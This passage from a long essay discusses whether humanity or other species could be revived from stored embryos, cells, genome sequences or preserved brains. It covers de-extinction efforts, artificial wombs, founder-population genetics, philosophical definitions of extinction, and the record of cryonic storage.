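If every human were dead, a custodian with frozen skin cells would need stored human eggs or would have to make them. Researchers can turn body cells into stem cells, and in laboratory animals they have turned those into working eggs and sperm. For the northern white rhinoceros, a nearly extinct subspecies, Turner and colleagues report only the precursors of eggs and sperm so far. If the method worked in humans, it would have two advantages over cloning. The eggs would contain human mitochondria from the stored cells, and a custodian could combine eggs and sperm from different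 donors to produce new people instead of copies, though each embryo would still need a womb.

### Starting from a sequence

Cloning requires an intact cell, so a sequence alone is much less useful. Turner and colleagues describe machines that build DNA strands of just over 1,000 letters in a single reaction. Researchers have used other methods to join such pieces into whole bacterial genomes and yeast chromosomes. The largest assemblies are millions of letters long, while even the smallest human chromosome has about 45 million. A person inherits two sets of about three billion letters each, so building a human genome from 1,000-letter strands would take about six million of them.

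That gap may well close, because the cost of making DNA is falling fast. A custodian who could make every chromosome would still face all the problems of cloning, and would face them with chromosomes that had never been in a living cell.

De-extinction projects avoid most of this work by editing the cells of a living relative. Mammoth remains contain plenty of DNA but no living cells. In 2021 Colossal announced that it would edit mammoth traits into an elephant embryo, and it aimed for a pregnancy in 2027. Kluger (2026) writes in *The Woolly Mammoth's Comeback Is Taking Longer Than Expected* that the company now expects a mammoth sometime in the 2030s.

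In April 2025 Colossal Biosciences said it had already succeeded with another animal, the dire wolf, a North American species that died out more than 12,500 years ago. *Colossal Announces World’s First De-Extinction* (2025) presented three white pups as dire wolves. The pups came from grey wolf cells. *Engineered proxies and the illusion of de-extinction*, a critique of the project, reports that the company edited the cells at about twenty places in the genome and used domestic dogs as egg donors and surrogates. It reports two live births from 45 embryos, a count that probably excludes the third pup.

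Dire wolves differed from grey wolves in more than size. Colossal's own analysis of fossil DNA, described in National Geographic, traces them to a cross between two older kinds of canid about 4.5 million years ago. Twenty edits to a grey wolf's genome could copy a few dire wolf traits but would leave most of the genome unchanged.

The specialist group on wild dogs at the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) did not accept the pups even as proxies. In a statement quoted by The Wildlife Society, the group found no evidence that the pups differ in form from grey wolves or resemble dire wolves. It added that nobody knows enough about how dire wolves looked and behaved to judge the likeness.

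Colossal's chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, defended the company by saying it was using the morphological species concept, which defines a species by its appearance. Live Science's *'Our animals are gray wolves'* notes that most scientists instead ask whether animals can breed together and have fertile young, and reports that Shapiro later acknowledged that the pups are grey wolves. Colossal Biosciences' *IUCN SSC Alignment* also defends the project, calling the pups proxies and saying the project's value lies in techniques that could help living species.

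The critics have the stronger argument. Both sides agree on how Colossal made the animals, and given those facts, "grey wolves with some dire wolf variants" is an accurate description. The project still has some value as a test of producing a healthy animal after making many edits at once.

Editing another species' genome would be a last resort for bringing back humans. If no human cells survived, the closest living relative to edit would be the chimpanzee, whose genome differs from ours at roughly 35 million single letters. Making only the changes that affect appearance might produce an ape that looked somewhat human, but there would be no reason to think it could learn to talk. Storing even a few vials of living human cells would avoid this problem, which is a strong reason to prefer cells to sequences.

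### How far artificial wombs have come

A machine that carried a human embryo from fertilization to birth would remove the need for a living woman. *Considering the Developing Entity in an Artificial Womb as a Patient* calls this total ectogenesis. The devices now in development are for partial ectogenesis, in which a woman carries the fetus for at least the first half of pregnancy. They are meant for babies born at 22 to 25 weeks, whose lungs are not ready for air.

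In most designs the fetus floats in a bag of synthetic amniotic fluid. Surgeons connect the umbilical vessels to an oxygenator, and the fetal heart pumps the blood through it. De Bie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Womb Technology for Extremely Premature Neonates*, reviewed five systems, all of them tested on animals:

| Team | Animal | Longest reported survival on the device |
|---|---|---|
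| Philadelphia | Lamb | 28 days |
| Ann Arbor | Lamb | 17 days |
| Perth and Sendai | Lamb | 14 days |
| Barcelona | Lamb | 7 days |
| Toronto | Piglet | 2 days |

Only the Philadelphia team had successfully moved animals off the device. Its lambs' lungs matured normally, and the survivors played, looked for food and responded to sights and sounds. Other teams reported dangerous swelling, and one of seven lambs in the Perth and Sendai study had a brain injury. De Bie and colleagues warn that the lambs were healthy, whereas very premature babies are often already ill. They add that a lamb's brain is less prone to bleeding than a baby's at the equivalent stage.

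The Barcelona team has since improved its prototype, which now supports fetuses for 21 days. The team reports 13 months of survival after birth with good brain development (Europa Press' *Desarrollan una placenta artificial donde los fetos prematuros pueden sobrevivir 21 días* (2026)). In September 2026 its leaders predicted a first human test in two or three years (Onda Cero's *Así funciona la placenta artificial que busca evitar secuelas en prematuros extremos* (2026)). Matt Kemp, who leads the Perth work, puts clinical use at least 10 to 15 years away and hopes to give babies perhaps three or four more weeks of growth (Xinhua's *Researchers working on artificial placentas for premature babies* (2026)). The two forecasts are compatible, since a first test can come many years before routine use.

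Researchers are also working on the early stages of pregnancy. Turner and colleagues cite an experiment that kept mouse embryos growing outside the body from day 5 to day 11, about half their gestation. However, *Modeling Post-Implantation Mammalian Embryogenesis Using Advanced In Vitro Systems*, a review from January 2026, concludes that laboratories still can't sustain embryos, or embryo-like structures made from stem cells, through the early formation of organs. The two reviews may differ in how they classify the mouse work, but neither describes a human embryo reaching that stage.

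Human organs start to form about three weeks after fertilization, which doctors count as the fifth week of pregnancy. Devices for premature babies are designed to take over at 22 weeks at the earliest. No machine can yet support a human for the seventeen weeks in between. During that time the embryo grows from a few millimetres to about the length of a hand and depends on a placenta that it builds together with the mother's tissue. The umbilical vessels of a very young fetus are also too small for these devices' tubes.

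Total ectogenesis may come sooner in other mammals. Colossal Biosciences reports that it has grown the fat-tailed dunnart, a mouse-sized marsupial, in each of three stages of an artificial womb, but has yet to carry an embryo from the first stage to the second. The company aims to produce a mammal entirely outside a body within the year. The dunnart is an easy case because its gestation lasts 13 days and marsupials do most of their growing after birth, in the pouch. In another project, which bears more directly on humans, Colossal has implanted a mouse placenta in a synthetic material, where the placenta has begun to connect to artificial blood vessels.

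The company's artificial eggshells are less relevant. Larson (2026) reports in *This chick hatched from an artificial egg* that they have produced 26 live chicks, but a bird's egg already contains the food the chick needs, so the shell has to do much less than a placenta.

### How many people it would take

If a custodian solved these problems and revived a group of people who had children together, how much of humanity's genetic variety would their descendants have? Geneticists often measure variety by heterozygosity, the chance that two copies of a gene picked at random from a population are different.

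Each person has two copies of every gene, so *N* unrelated founders bring 2*N* copies. If the founders contribute equally and mate at random, two copies drawn at random from the next generation have a 1/(2*N*) chance of descending from the same founding copy, in which case they are identical. Otherwise they are as likely to differ as two copies from the old population. The founders' descendants therefore keep a share 1 − 1/(2*N*) of the original heterozygosity.

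That share is large even for small groups, but it mostly reflects common variants. Rare ones are much easier to lose. If a variant makes up a fraction *p* of the copies in the old population, the chance that at least one founder carries it is 1 − (1 − *p*)²ᴺ. The last column of the table gives this chance for a variant that makes up 1 per cent of copies.

| Founders | Heterozygosity kept | Chance of including the rare variant |
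|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 75% | 4% |
| 10 | 95% | 18% |
| 50 | 99% | 63% |
| 500 | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Fifty people would keep nearly all the heterozygosity but miss more than a third of the variants at this frequency and a much larger share of rarer ones. Losing most of these variants would do no harm, but a few might protect their carriers against a disease that has not appeared yet, and nobody could tell in advance which ones.

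The row for one founder is only a mathematical limit, since one person cannot have children alone. Making more clones would not help, because a hundred clones of one woman would all be female and carry only her two copies of each gene. Archerd's four embryos had the same two parents, so however many such siblings a custodian revived, their descendants could keep no more than 75 per cent. An uneven sex ratio also reduces variety. One man and nine women are genetically equivalent to fewer than four founders in equal numbers of each sex, and would keep about 86 per cent, compared with 95 for five men and five women.

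Genetic variety keeps falling for as long as the population stays small. A population of ten loses a twentieth of its remaining variety each generation, so about 60 per cent is left after ten generations. A population of fifty would still have about 90 per cent. The group's growth rate can therefore matter as much as its starting size, and growth would be slow if every early pregnancy needed one of a few machines.

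Inbreeding would also make harmful recessive genes take effect more often. Suppose each of ten founders carries one copy of a different gene variant that kills any child who inherits two copies. Each variant then makes up one in twenty copies of its gene. Once the founders' descendants are mating at random, a child has a 1 in 400 chance of inheriting two copies of a given variant. With ten such variants, about 2.5 per cent of children would die. In a large population where each variant made up one in a thousand copies, about one child in 100,000 would die. The group could survive losses of 2.5 per cent, but milder variants would add to them, as would any harmful variants that became more common by chance.

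Real populations have survived bottlenecks of this size. About 3,000 Przewalski's horses descend from 12 animals, and every living black-footed ferret, apart from the clones and their young, descends from seven. By the formula, these founders would have carried 96 and 93 per cent of the original heterozygosity. Yet Revive & Restore, the conservation group that helped clone the ferrets, says that Willa's samples hold three times the genetic diversity of the living population. The group may be using a different measure of diversity, but a loss that large would be hard to explain by the number of founders alone. Kinship among the founders, unequal breeding and generations in small groups could all have contributed.

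Willa's clones also show how a store can help after a population has been founded. Her genes returned to the population more than thirty years after her tissue was frozen. A custodian could do the same for humans, starting with a few people and adding founders from storage as the group became able to raise more children.

Sequences have an advantage here, because storing another genome costs almost nothing and a single memory crystal can hold far more genomes than a founding population would need. The Southampton team wrote one genome, which is enough for one founder. Adding more would be easy, but every genome would still need an egg and a womb.

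### A late twin with other memories

A clone grown from Ruth's skin cells would start life as a baby, with Ruth's nuclear genome and usually another woman's mitochondria. In some ways she would be less like Ruth than an identical twin is, because identical twins share an egg and a womb, and usually a home. She would be someone new on the psychological view of identity, because she would have none of Ruth's memories, and on the biological view, because she would be a different animal.

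The child would also need years of care. Lambs stand and walk soon after birth, but human babies are helpless, and they learn to speak from people who speak to them.

If no humans were left, the custodian would have to feed, hold and talk to the first children, and no child has ever been raised without humans. A custodian with good archives could teach them Greek or carpentry from recordings, and they might in time pass those skills on. The frozen cells would have supplied children able to learn the skills, but the skills themselves would come from the archives and the teaching.

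## Deciding whether a species that exists only in storage is extinct

Biologists usually call a species extinct once its last member has died. The last bucardo, a Pyrenean wild goat, died on 6 January 2000, but some of her skin cells were already stored in liquid nitrogen. Searle notes in *Anabiosis and the Liminal Geographies of De/extinction* (2020) that no mammal had ever died out and left living cells behind. If those cells count as bucardos, the bucardo has never been extinct. If they don't, it went extinct in 2000, and a clone born in 2003 reversed the extinction for the few minutes it lived.

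Two common definitions of extinction give different results for dormant organisms. Odenbaugh, in *Philosophy and ethics of de-extinction*, quotes an ecology dictionary that calls a species extinct when none of its members is living. He contrasts this with the paleobiologist Michael Hannah's definition, under which extinction occurs when the last member dies. Researchers have grown fertile plants of the narrow-leafed campion from fruit tissue that had lain in Siberian permafrost for 30,000 years. If that tissue had been all that remained of the species, the campion would have been extinct by the dictionary's definition until someone grew it again. Odenbaugh prefers Hannah's definition, by which it would not have been extinct, because its last member had not died. He concludes that when someone brings a species back, people were wrong to have called it extinct.

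Hannah's wording also fits Gilmore's account of death. A frozen embryo is not living, but it has not died, because it can resume its life without repair. A species reduced to frozen embryos would therefore have no living members but would not be extinct. A frozen skin cell is harder to classify, because it may not be a member of its species.

### Counting cells as members

Ben Novak argues in *De-Extinction* that a single cell can count as an individual of its species. Every organism passes through a single-cell stage, so he counts any cell that someone can induce to develop into the later stages. Fertilized eggs qualify most easily, and cloning and stem cell methods make many kinds of body cell qualify too. By this count, the bucardo, a wild goat with no living animals left, still has a population of several million genetically identical single cells.

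Novak calls a species that exists only in storage evolutionarily torpid. It persists, but it has stopped reproducing and therefore stopped evolving. He thinks it is a mistake to call it extinct. He also classes the northern white rhino as torpid, because the two adults still alive when he wrote could not breed without help and the species' future lay in frozen cells from a dozen genetic lines. He asks whether the rhino would go extinct when the last adult died and then stop being extinct when the first calf was born from stored cells. If the stored cells count as members of the species, the last adult's death would not make it extinct.

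The criterion admits some stores and excludes others:

- Frozen fertilized eggs and embryos qualify.
- Living body cells qualify if technicians can clone them or turn them into embryos by way of stem cells.
- Frozen tissue can qualify even if nobody prepared it for storage. Novak counts as a partial success the embryos that researchers made from gastric-brooding frog tissue that had been frozen for over thirty years.
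- Museum skins, bones, ancient DNA and sequence files do not qualify. If nothing else is left, the species is extinct.

Sperm is a borderline case. A sperm cell cannot grow into an animal by itself, so it seems to fail the test. But Novak reserves "globally extinct" for species with no reproductive material "of any kind", which suggests that stored sperm alone would keep a species out of that category. Frozen sperm and eggs together presumably pass the test.

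Novak is right that biotechnology has blurred the line between a dead species and a living one, but his way of counting leads to the strange conclusion that the last female bucardo was not the last bucardo. A living goat has an enormous number of skin cells that could in principle be cloned, and his method would count each one as an individual. A defender could count only cells outside a living body, but then a cell would become a member of its species when a technician scraped it off. It seems more accurate to call a frozen skin cell a piece of a dead animal from which someone might make a new one. An embryo has a better claim to be a member of its species, since it is already developing into an animal and needs only a womb.

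Whether a cell is "reproductively competent" also depends on the technology available. When the Frozen Zoo opened in 1975, nobody could make a mammal from an adult's skin cell. A species whose last animal died that year, leaving only skin cells, would have been extinct until cloning worked and torpid afterwards, though the cells in the freezer had not changed. Novak could avoid this by counting any cell that a future method might turn into a living organism. He would then have to say how far into the future to look, much as Merkle has to say which repairs are possible in principle.

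### Whether a lineage can restart

The philosopher David Hull held that species, "once extinct, can never come into existence again", as quoted in Slater and Clatterbuck's *A Pragmatic Approach to the Possibility of De-Extinction*. He saw a species as a historical individual, more like a particular person or nation than a chemical element. Gold can disappear from the universe and reappear, because anything with the right atomic number is gold, but on Hull's view a species is a stretch of ancestry with a beginning and an end. Hull meant this as a point about how evolutionary biologists use the concept of a species, so better technology would not change it.

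If a kind of wild turkey gave rise to birds genetically identical to the dodo, Hull would call them a second species, because they did not descend from dodos. He reasons that reproduction always happens locally, with one generation producing the next, so a break in that chain ends the species and whatever comes after it is a new species.

Slater and Clatterbuck think this argument assumes what it has to prove. Ordinary reproduction works without gaps, but the dispute is about whether an artificial process could bridge one. A watch that is taken apart and put back together is still the same watch, so being an individual does not obviously rule out a gap. They also cite Philip Kitcher's example of a lizard species thought to have arisen from a cross between two others. If it died out and the same cross produced indistinguishable lizards again, Kitcher would see no biological point in calling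 them a different species.

A simpler reply for stored cells is that the chain of descent may never have broken. The cells remain in the vial, and when they thaw they divide and pass on copies of their DNA. Odenbaugh compares this with in vitro fertilization, in which technicians do much of the work and nobody doubts that the baby is human. Thaddeus Pierce was frozen as an embryo for about thirty years before he was born, and he clearly belongs to the same species as other people. Someone who accepts Hull's view can therefore treat a population grown from frozen cells as the old species, but would also have to agree with Novak that no extinction had taken place, because the lineage never ended.

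A stored DNA sequence has a weaker claim to continuity because no cell connects the old animals to the new. Someone reads the DNA, stores the letters and later makes new DNA from them. Slater and Clatterbuck point out that ordinary reproduction doesn't require any particular DNA molecule to survive from one generation to the next either, and that a chain of copying might be enough. They also give a counterexample to show that not every causal link is enough. If biologists redesigned a hardy elephant using dead mammoths as inspiration, its traits would depend on the mammoths' traits, but it would not be descended from them.

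Andrew Davinack and Charlotte Daniels of Wheaton College in Massachusetts recently defended the lineage view in *Biology Letters*. Nield (2026), in *Here's Why The Dire Wolf Really Wasn't Brought Back From Extinction*, reports their argument that extinction ends an evolutionary lineage and is more than a loss of genetic information. They call the mistake of equating the two "lineage-genome conflation". Even an accurate reconstructed genome, they write, is at most a partial snapshot of one organism, whereas a species is a population with its own history of selection, migration and chance. They consider preserved cells and embryos more promising than stored sequences because they give greater biological continuity. By their reasoning, the bucardo clone had a better claim to being a bucardo than Colossal's wolves have to being dire wolves.

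### Species defined by traits or genes

On other views, a species is a set of organisms that resemble one another closely enough, or that could breed together. A species can then go extinct and later return, because new organisms with the same traits as the old ones belong to the same species. Even a population built from a genome sequence would belong to it if the match were close enough.

A clone of the last bucardo clearly matches its species, because it is about as similar to a bucardo as one goat can be to another. The usual objection is that species have no fixed set of traits or genes that every member shares, but this only makes the boundary of a species vague.

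Leonard Finkelman and Helena Siipi argue that whether a species can return depends on how one defines a species. On their strict reading of the interbreeding test, two animals belong to the same species only if they can actually mate. A revived mammoth could never meet this test, since the old mammoths are all dead. Slater and Clatterbuck agree that the definition matters but find this reading too demanding, because it would also put two females, or a woman and her distant ancestor, in different species. Siipi and Finkelman also think the possibility of cloning affects whether a species counts as extinct. According to Novak, the bucardo would be "non-extinct" on their account, because someone could still recover it.

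The philosopher Julien Delord distinguishes several senses of extinction. A species is functionally extinct when its remaining members cannot continue it, demographically extinct when none is alive, and finally extinct when nothing is left that anyone could use to rebuild it. The last sense closely resembles information-theoretic death. A species that exists only in a freezer would be demographically extinct but not finally extinct.

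Delord also argues that real resurrection is impossible whether a species is a collection of organisms or a continuous living process. If it is a collection, organisms that appear after a gap still belong to it, so the species was never truly extinct. If it is a process, it ended with the last animal, and the later organisms belong to another process, such as that of the surrogate species. Slater and Clatterbuck avoid this conclusion by dropping the requirement that extinction be permanent. They call a species extinct when it has no living members, whether or not it will have more later.

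They argue that whether a stored species counts as extinct should depend on the purpose of the classification. A cloned mammoth raised by elephants might be a good guide to how mammoths' bodies worked but a poor one to how they behaved, so biologists could count it as a mammoth for the first purpose but not the second. If disease wiped out every potato and someone grew new ones from banked seed a thousand years later, it would be hard to deny that these were potatoes.

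But a species is harder to revive for some purposes than for others. Slater and Clatterbuck cite conservation biologists who hold that a species in nature has to be an evolving population, so it could be lost even while specimens survived in zoos. They also consider the value people place on a species' history. If the *Mona Lisa* burned, a perfect replica would be just as beautiful, but the object Leonardo painted would still be lost. Someone who values polar bears as the product of a long, independent evolution might see a similar loss in polar bears that technicians had to keep reviving.

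This approach handles the range of cases better than any single definition. It is less useful to someone who wants one answer on whether a species is extinct, because people with different purposes can correctly reach different answers about the same frozen samples.

### Whether torpor makes extinction trivial

One objection to Novak is that if any lost species might someday be revived, nobody could ever declare one extinct. Odenbaugh replies that DNA does not last. A 2012 estimate put the limit for extracting information from DNA at about 1.5 million years, so species lost before then are permanently extinct. Quanta Magazine (2022) gives DNA a half-life of only about 521 years, which would leave a thousandth of it after some 5,200 years, though cold slows the decay greatly. Researchers have read older DNA since 2012, but the reply holds as long as there is some limit, and the dinosaurs died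 out far too long ago for any plausible one.

This answers people who think readable DNA is enough to keep a species from extinction, but the answer works only for very old species. Searle quotes the scholar Stephanie Turner, who writes that mammoths and Neanderthals "continue to exist as genetic codes residing in their remains". Neanderthal DNA is well within the limit. If a readable genome prevents extinction, the Neanderthals never went extinct, which is very hard to believe because they have been gone for tens of thousands of years.

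Decay also sets no limit once someone has copied the sequence onto a more durable medium. A species whose genome was on one of the Southampton team's glass discs could not go extinct while the disc survived, even if every cell and bone had disappeared.

Novak requires viable cells, so he does not need Odenbaugh's reply. Nearly all species that died out left no such cells, and in 2018 he knew of only a handful that were torpid. A torpid species can also become extinct, when its last vial warms up. People would say much the same of a plant whose last seeds were destroyed in a fire, even if it seems odd to date an extinction to a freezer failure.

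The objection has more force for the future. Turner and colleagues report that every continent now has collections like the Frozen Zoo, and if these keep growing, few well-known animals will ever be extinct by Novak's criterion, however long they have been gone from the wild. "Extinct" would still have a clear meaning, but it would no longer apply to most of the losses that conservationists want to prevent.

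### The case for protecting living animals

Novak treats the death of the last animal as a pause. Longreads (2026) quotes the historian Sadiah Qureshi's objection that this "transforms extinction from a permanent loss into a temporary inconvenience", and summarizes the worry that it draws attention and money away from living species. In *Reversing extinction* (2026), Qureshi asks why anyone would pay to protect living animals if frozen material relieves the guilt of losing them.

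Slater and Clatterbuck point out that conservation campaigns often raise money by warning that a panda or a whale will be gone forever, and that protecting one popular animal's habitat also protects many species the public has never heard of. If people stopped believing the warning, those other species could lose their protection, and probably nobody would revive them. Conservationists could reply that a revived polar bear would still need sea ice, so its habitat would still need protecting. That argument is sound, but it may raise less money than a warning of permanent loss.

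There is some evidence that talk of revival has this effect. The conservation researchers Black, Dearden and Buckley (2025), writing after Colossal's dire wolf announcement, say that the promise of de-extinction has led decision-makers in US government agencies to question the need to fund protection for threatened species. Novak's criterion does not support that announcement, because he classes animals edited from a living relative as a new species. The episode therefore suggests that loose claims about revival can do harm, but it shows little about the effect of calling a species torpid.

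Novak calls the argument about diverted funds "poorly defensible", on the grounds that de-extinction continues existing conservation methods. The MIT Press Reader's *What Is ‘De-Extinction’ Really For?* reports that mammoth research has led to discoveries that may protect captive Asian elephants from a deadly herpes virus. Qureshi's worry remains, because the label can make officials complacent even when the research is useful.

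Gaps in the law add to the risk. According to High Country News, the US Endangered Species Act and its policies offer little guidance on whether releasing engineered lookalikes of an endangered fish would meet that fish's recovery goals.

Qureshi's argument concerns the consequences of a label, so it cannot show that frozen cells are not members of a species. But where biology leaves a choice of categories, consequences are a good reason for choosing one. Official lists could record separately that no animals are left and that cells are in storage, so that readers would not have to decide whether the species is extinct.

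### Human extinction

EA Forum's *Human extinction* defines human extinction as the destruction of all members of *Homo sapiens*. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, says most people understand it as the disappearance of our species "entirely and forever". If only an archive remained, the word "forever" would raise the same problem as the permanence test for death, because whether the species was extinct would depend on whether a custodian later revived anyone. Anyone deciding at the time would need a criterion based on what the archive contains.

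Torres notes that many futurists use "humanity" more broadly, to include any successors we might have, even entirely nonbiological ones. Some add that successors must have a moral status comparable to ours. An AI custodian might count as a successor on this definition, in which case humanity would persist even if nothing were stored. Emulations of stored people might count too, although *Homo sapiens* would have no living members. Torres calls the end of our species "terminal" extinction and its end without any successors "final" extinction, terms discussed on Futures Podcast's *Human Extinction w/ Dr. Émile P. Torres & Prof. Steve Fuller*. Anyone who says that a store would prevent human extinction should say which kind it would prevent.

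Torres also distinguishes Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. A catastrophe that left humans only in storage would kill about eight billion people, and no embryo or cell line could undo their deaths. Stored cells are relevant only to Being Extinct. Some philosophers consider this state the worst part of extinction because of all the future people who would never live, while others do not consider it bad at all. Reviving vitrified people, however, would also reverse a small part of the loss in Going Extinct.

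The accounts give these verdicts on *Homo sapiens* if a single kind of store were all that remained:

| What remains | Has the last member died? | Novak's criterion | Anyone revived, if a species is a lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryos | No, if an embryo is a member | Torpid, if something can carry them | Old species |
| Living body cells | Yes | Torpid, if someone can turn them into people | Old species, if cells can continue the lineage |
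| Sequences | Yes | Extinct | New species, unless copying is enough |
| Vitrified people | Yes, if they are all dead | Torpid, if some of their cells are viable | Old species |

The species would probably not be extinct if human embryos were still in storage. A frozen embryo is a human organism at a very early stage, and it has not died. The main doubt is whether it is an individual yet. An embryo can still split into twins for about two weeks after fertilization, and some philosophers hold that no individual organism exists until that is no longer possible. Clinics freeze embryos in the first week, so anyone who accepts this argument should treat them like body cells when deciding whether the species is extinct.

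Novak says that embryos could recover a species, provided that suitable surrogate mothers existed. The bucardo had close relatives that could carry its young, but no other species has ever carried a human pregnancy. Without women or a working artificial womb, human embryos might fail his test of competence. By Hannah's definition, humanity would still not be extinct, since a species can lose the ability to reproduce before its last member dies. It would be much like the northern white rhino, and without help it would become extinct when the last embryos died.

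If only body cells remained, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct in the ordinary sense, because each cell would be a remnant of someone who had died. Novak would call the species torpid, but he could agree with his critics that no person was left and that a child grown from the cells would be human. The child would have a human body and genome, and an unbroken line of cells would connect it to the earlier population. If the custodian grew such a child, it would be most natural to say that the species had gone extinct and the custodian had reversed the extinction.

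The species would be extinct by both Hannah's criterion and Novak's if only its genome sequences were stored. If a custodian built a person from a stored sequence, views based on traits or genes would place that person in the old species, while a strict lineage view would call the person the first of a new one. Slater and Clatterbuck's approach is useful here because it lets a historian of evolution record the break without giving a doctor or a court any reason to treat the person as anything other than human.

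If only vitrified people remained, humanity's status would depend on whether they were dead. On Gilmore's account, the people now in storage are probably dead, in which case the species would have lost its last member. On Merkle's criterion, some may not be dead, and the species would then survive for as long as any of them remained recoverable. Even if they were all dead, their bodies might contain cells that could grow after thawing, which would be enough for the species to be in torpor. A chemically fixed brain has no such cells, so if nobody could repair or emulate it, it would be at most a source of DNA sequence.

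A custodian who repaired a vitrified woman would bring back someone who already belonged to the species. By Odenbaugh's reasoning, her revival would show that humans had never been extinct. But if she were the only person the custodian could repair, she would be alive but have no mate, like the last bucardo in 1999.

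## Estimating the chance that a store leads to revival

Ruth died of cancer, and a team then fixed her brain with aldehyde. Her revival depends on four conditions. Her brain must have kept the information that made her who she was. The store has to last until someone can use that information. Someone has to develop a revival method that works on a brain like hers. Then a custodian has to decide to use it on her.

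Her chance of revival is the product of four probabilities:

P(revival) = P(kept) × P(lasts | kept) × P(method | kept, lasts) × P(used | kept, lasts, method)

The bar means "given that", so each probability assumes the earlier conditions hold. Nobody has measured any of them. Researchers have asked experts whether a preserved brain keeps its information, and cryonics providers have about sixty years' experience keeping bodies cold. There are only forecasts for a method of revival, and hardly any evidence about what a custodian would decide.

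### What neuroscientists and doctors think

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?* (2025). They emailed 273 people who had published on the physical traces of memory and 3,830 who had presented at a computational neuroscience conference, and offered gift cards for completing the survey. About 12 per cent of the memory researchers and 7 per cent of the conference presenters replied.

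Respondents to the survey estimated the probability that an animal's brain, preserved by aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation under ideal conditions, would keep enough information for someone to decode "at least some long-term memories". The median was 41 per cent, but the answers clustered around 10 and 75 per cent, so few respondents may have given an answer near the median.

A brain that had kept a single memory would pass that test, so the survey also asked about emulation. The median estimate was a 40 per cent chance that someone could in theory use the preserved brain, and recordings from other animals of its species, to build an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour. The median rose to 62 per cent if recordings had been taken from the same animal before preservation. Ruth left no recordings, so the lower figure applies to her. Emulation needs far more information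 than decoding one memory, yet the 40 per cent median is almost the same as the median for decoding. Either many respondents think preservation keeps nearly all of a brain's information or nearly none of it, or the estimates are very rough. Some respondents described their answers as "wild speculation".

The disagreement seems to be about whether structure is enough. About 46 per cent of respondents agreed that a static snapshot of a brain, including its molecules, would in principle make it possible to read out a specific memory, and 32 per cent disagreed. The median estimate for decoding memories was 30 per cent among the memory researchers and 50 per cent among the conference group. Only 33 memory researchers took part and the difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no reason to think that specialists are more hopeful.

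*Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, by the same three authors, reports an October 2025 survey of 334 American doctors, recruited and paid through Sermo, an online platform for healthcare professionals. The doctors read about an elderly patient with a sound mind who was preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest. Scans and biopsies then showed that the brain was intact down to the synapses and the distribution of key molecules. The median estimate was a 25.5 per cent chance that the brain still held a significant amount of the information behind memory and personality, "such that it may be technologically possible to revive this patient". Asked separately whether preservation could allow some form of revival, 47 per cent found it implausible and 28 per cent found it plausible.

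That wording mixes two conditions, so a doctor who was sure that the memories survived but doubted that anyone could ever use them might have given a low number. Also, few doctors study how brains store memories. Doctors who knew more about preservation gave higher estimates, which could mean that the evidence is persuasive or that enthusiasts read more about the subject.

Multiplying the two surveys' results would give about 10 per cent, but this would count the same doubt twice because both surveys mainly address the first condition.

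All three authors have ties to brain preservation. In a preprint of the first survey, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues disclose that McKenzie works for a brain preservation organization, that Kendziorra runs the cryonics provider Tomorrow Biostasis, and that CryoDAO, on whose board Kendziorra sits, funded the research. Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book subtitled *How and Why We Should Abolish Death*. They published their questions and the neuroscientists' responses, so anyone can check the medians, but self-selection is harder to check. The neuroscientists' invitation mentioned only memory, while the doctors' invitation mentioned preservation after death, which may have attracted people already interested in the idea.

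### From the ideal case to a real client

Neither survey asked about a typical client. Song and Dever describe the case of one of Song's academic mentors, who died in 2016 after a week in a coma with no blood reaching one hemisphere of his brain. Alcor had promised him a free preservation, but nobody told the company he had died until Song heard two hours later and called. Alcor took days to recover the body, then froze it without cryoprotectant.

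Disease can also destroy memories before death, and no preservation method could recover them. *Will Cryonics Work?*, an essay on Merkle's website, puts the risk that dementia causes significant memory loss at very roughly 10 per cent.

Someone judging a whole group of clients should lower the first probability to allow for cases like these. If one client in five came close to the ideal and the rest kept nothing useful, the average chance would fall from 40 per cent to 8 per cent. The one in five is an invented figure, because nobody has examined enough stored brains to estimate the real proportion. Ruth's estimate does not need this correction, because her brain passed the tracing test.

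### The record of keeping bodies cold

Stored tissue deteriorates little in a working tank. *Will Cryonics Work?* calculates that background radiation would take about 6,000 years to deliver a dose that would kill a living person. Most of the risk is that the people and organizations responsible for keeping the tank full will fail to do so.

Perry (1992), who later managed the care of Alcor's stored clients, traced what happened to the first people in cryonic storage. Of 17 documented freezings up to 1973, 16 ended in failure. The worst losses were at a cemetery in Chatsworth, a suburb of Los Angeles, where Robert Nelson of the Cryonics Society of California kept capsules in an underground vault. Nine people thawed there:

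- Four were in one capsule. In 1969 Nelson and a mortician had cut it open, taken out the man inside, and packed him back in with three others. Relatives stopped paying, and Nelson seems to have let all four thaw by about the end of 1971.
- Three, including an eight-year-old girl, were in a capsule with faulty vacuum insulation. Around mid-1974 someone found that it had been without liquid nitrogen for a long time.
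- Two, a six-year-old boy and a man, were in a third capsule until Nelson's operation ended in April 1979.

Relatives sued. A court found Nelson liable for fraud, and the award against Nelson and the mortician came to nearly a million dollars.

Poor maintenance was also a problem. In New Jersey, a policeman named Nicholas DeBlasio maintained a capsule holding his wife and another woman. It had no gauge and went seven weeks between fills, by which time it was nearly empty. In 1978 someone breaking ice off the lid damaged the vacuum jacket. After further failures in 1979 and 1980, both bodies had decomposed. Mike Darwin, who helped remove them, said they were lost "not because of lack of money, but because of lack of sense".

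James Bedford was the exception because his family removed him from the society's care soon after his preservation. His son kept him in several places before transferring him to Alcor. Inside Science reports that an inspection in 1991 found him still frozen, with no obvious deterioration.

Later providers changed how clients pay. According to *The Allocation of Long Term Care Costs at Alcor*, each client's fee includes a lump sum for a common fund, which covers bills such as liquid nitrogen and rent. Alcor aims to meet these costs from investment income alone. It placed the fund in a trust, which became irrevocable in 1999, so that its directors could not spend the money on something else. It set up a second trust in 2016 to hold most of the investments. Every trustee must have signed up for storage, and three of the five on each board should normally have a relative or partner already in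 it. These rules fit Perry's main lesson, that people with no plans to be stored tend to give up.

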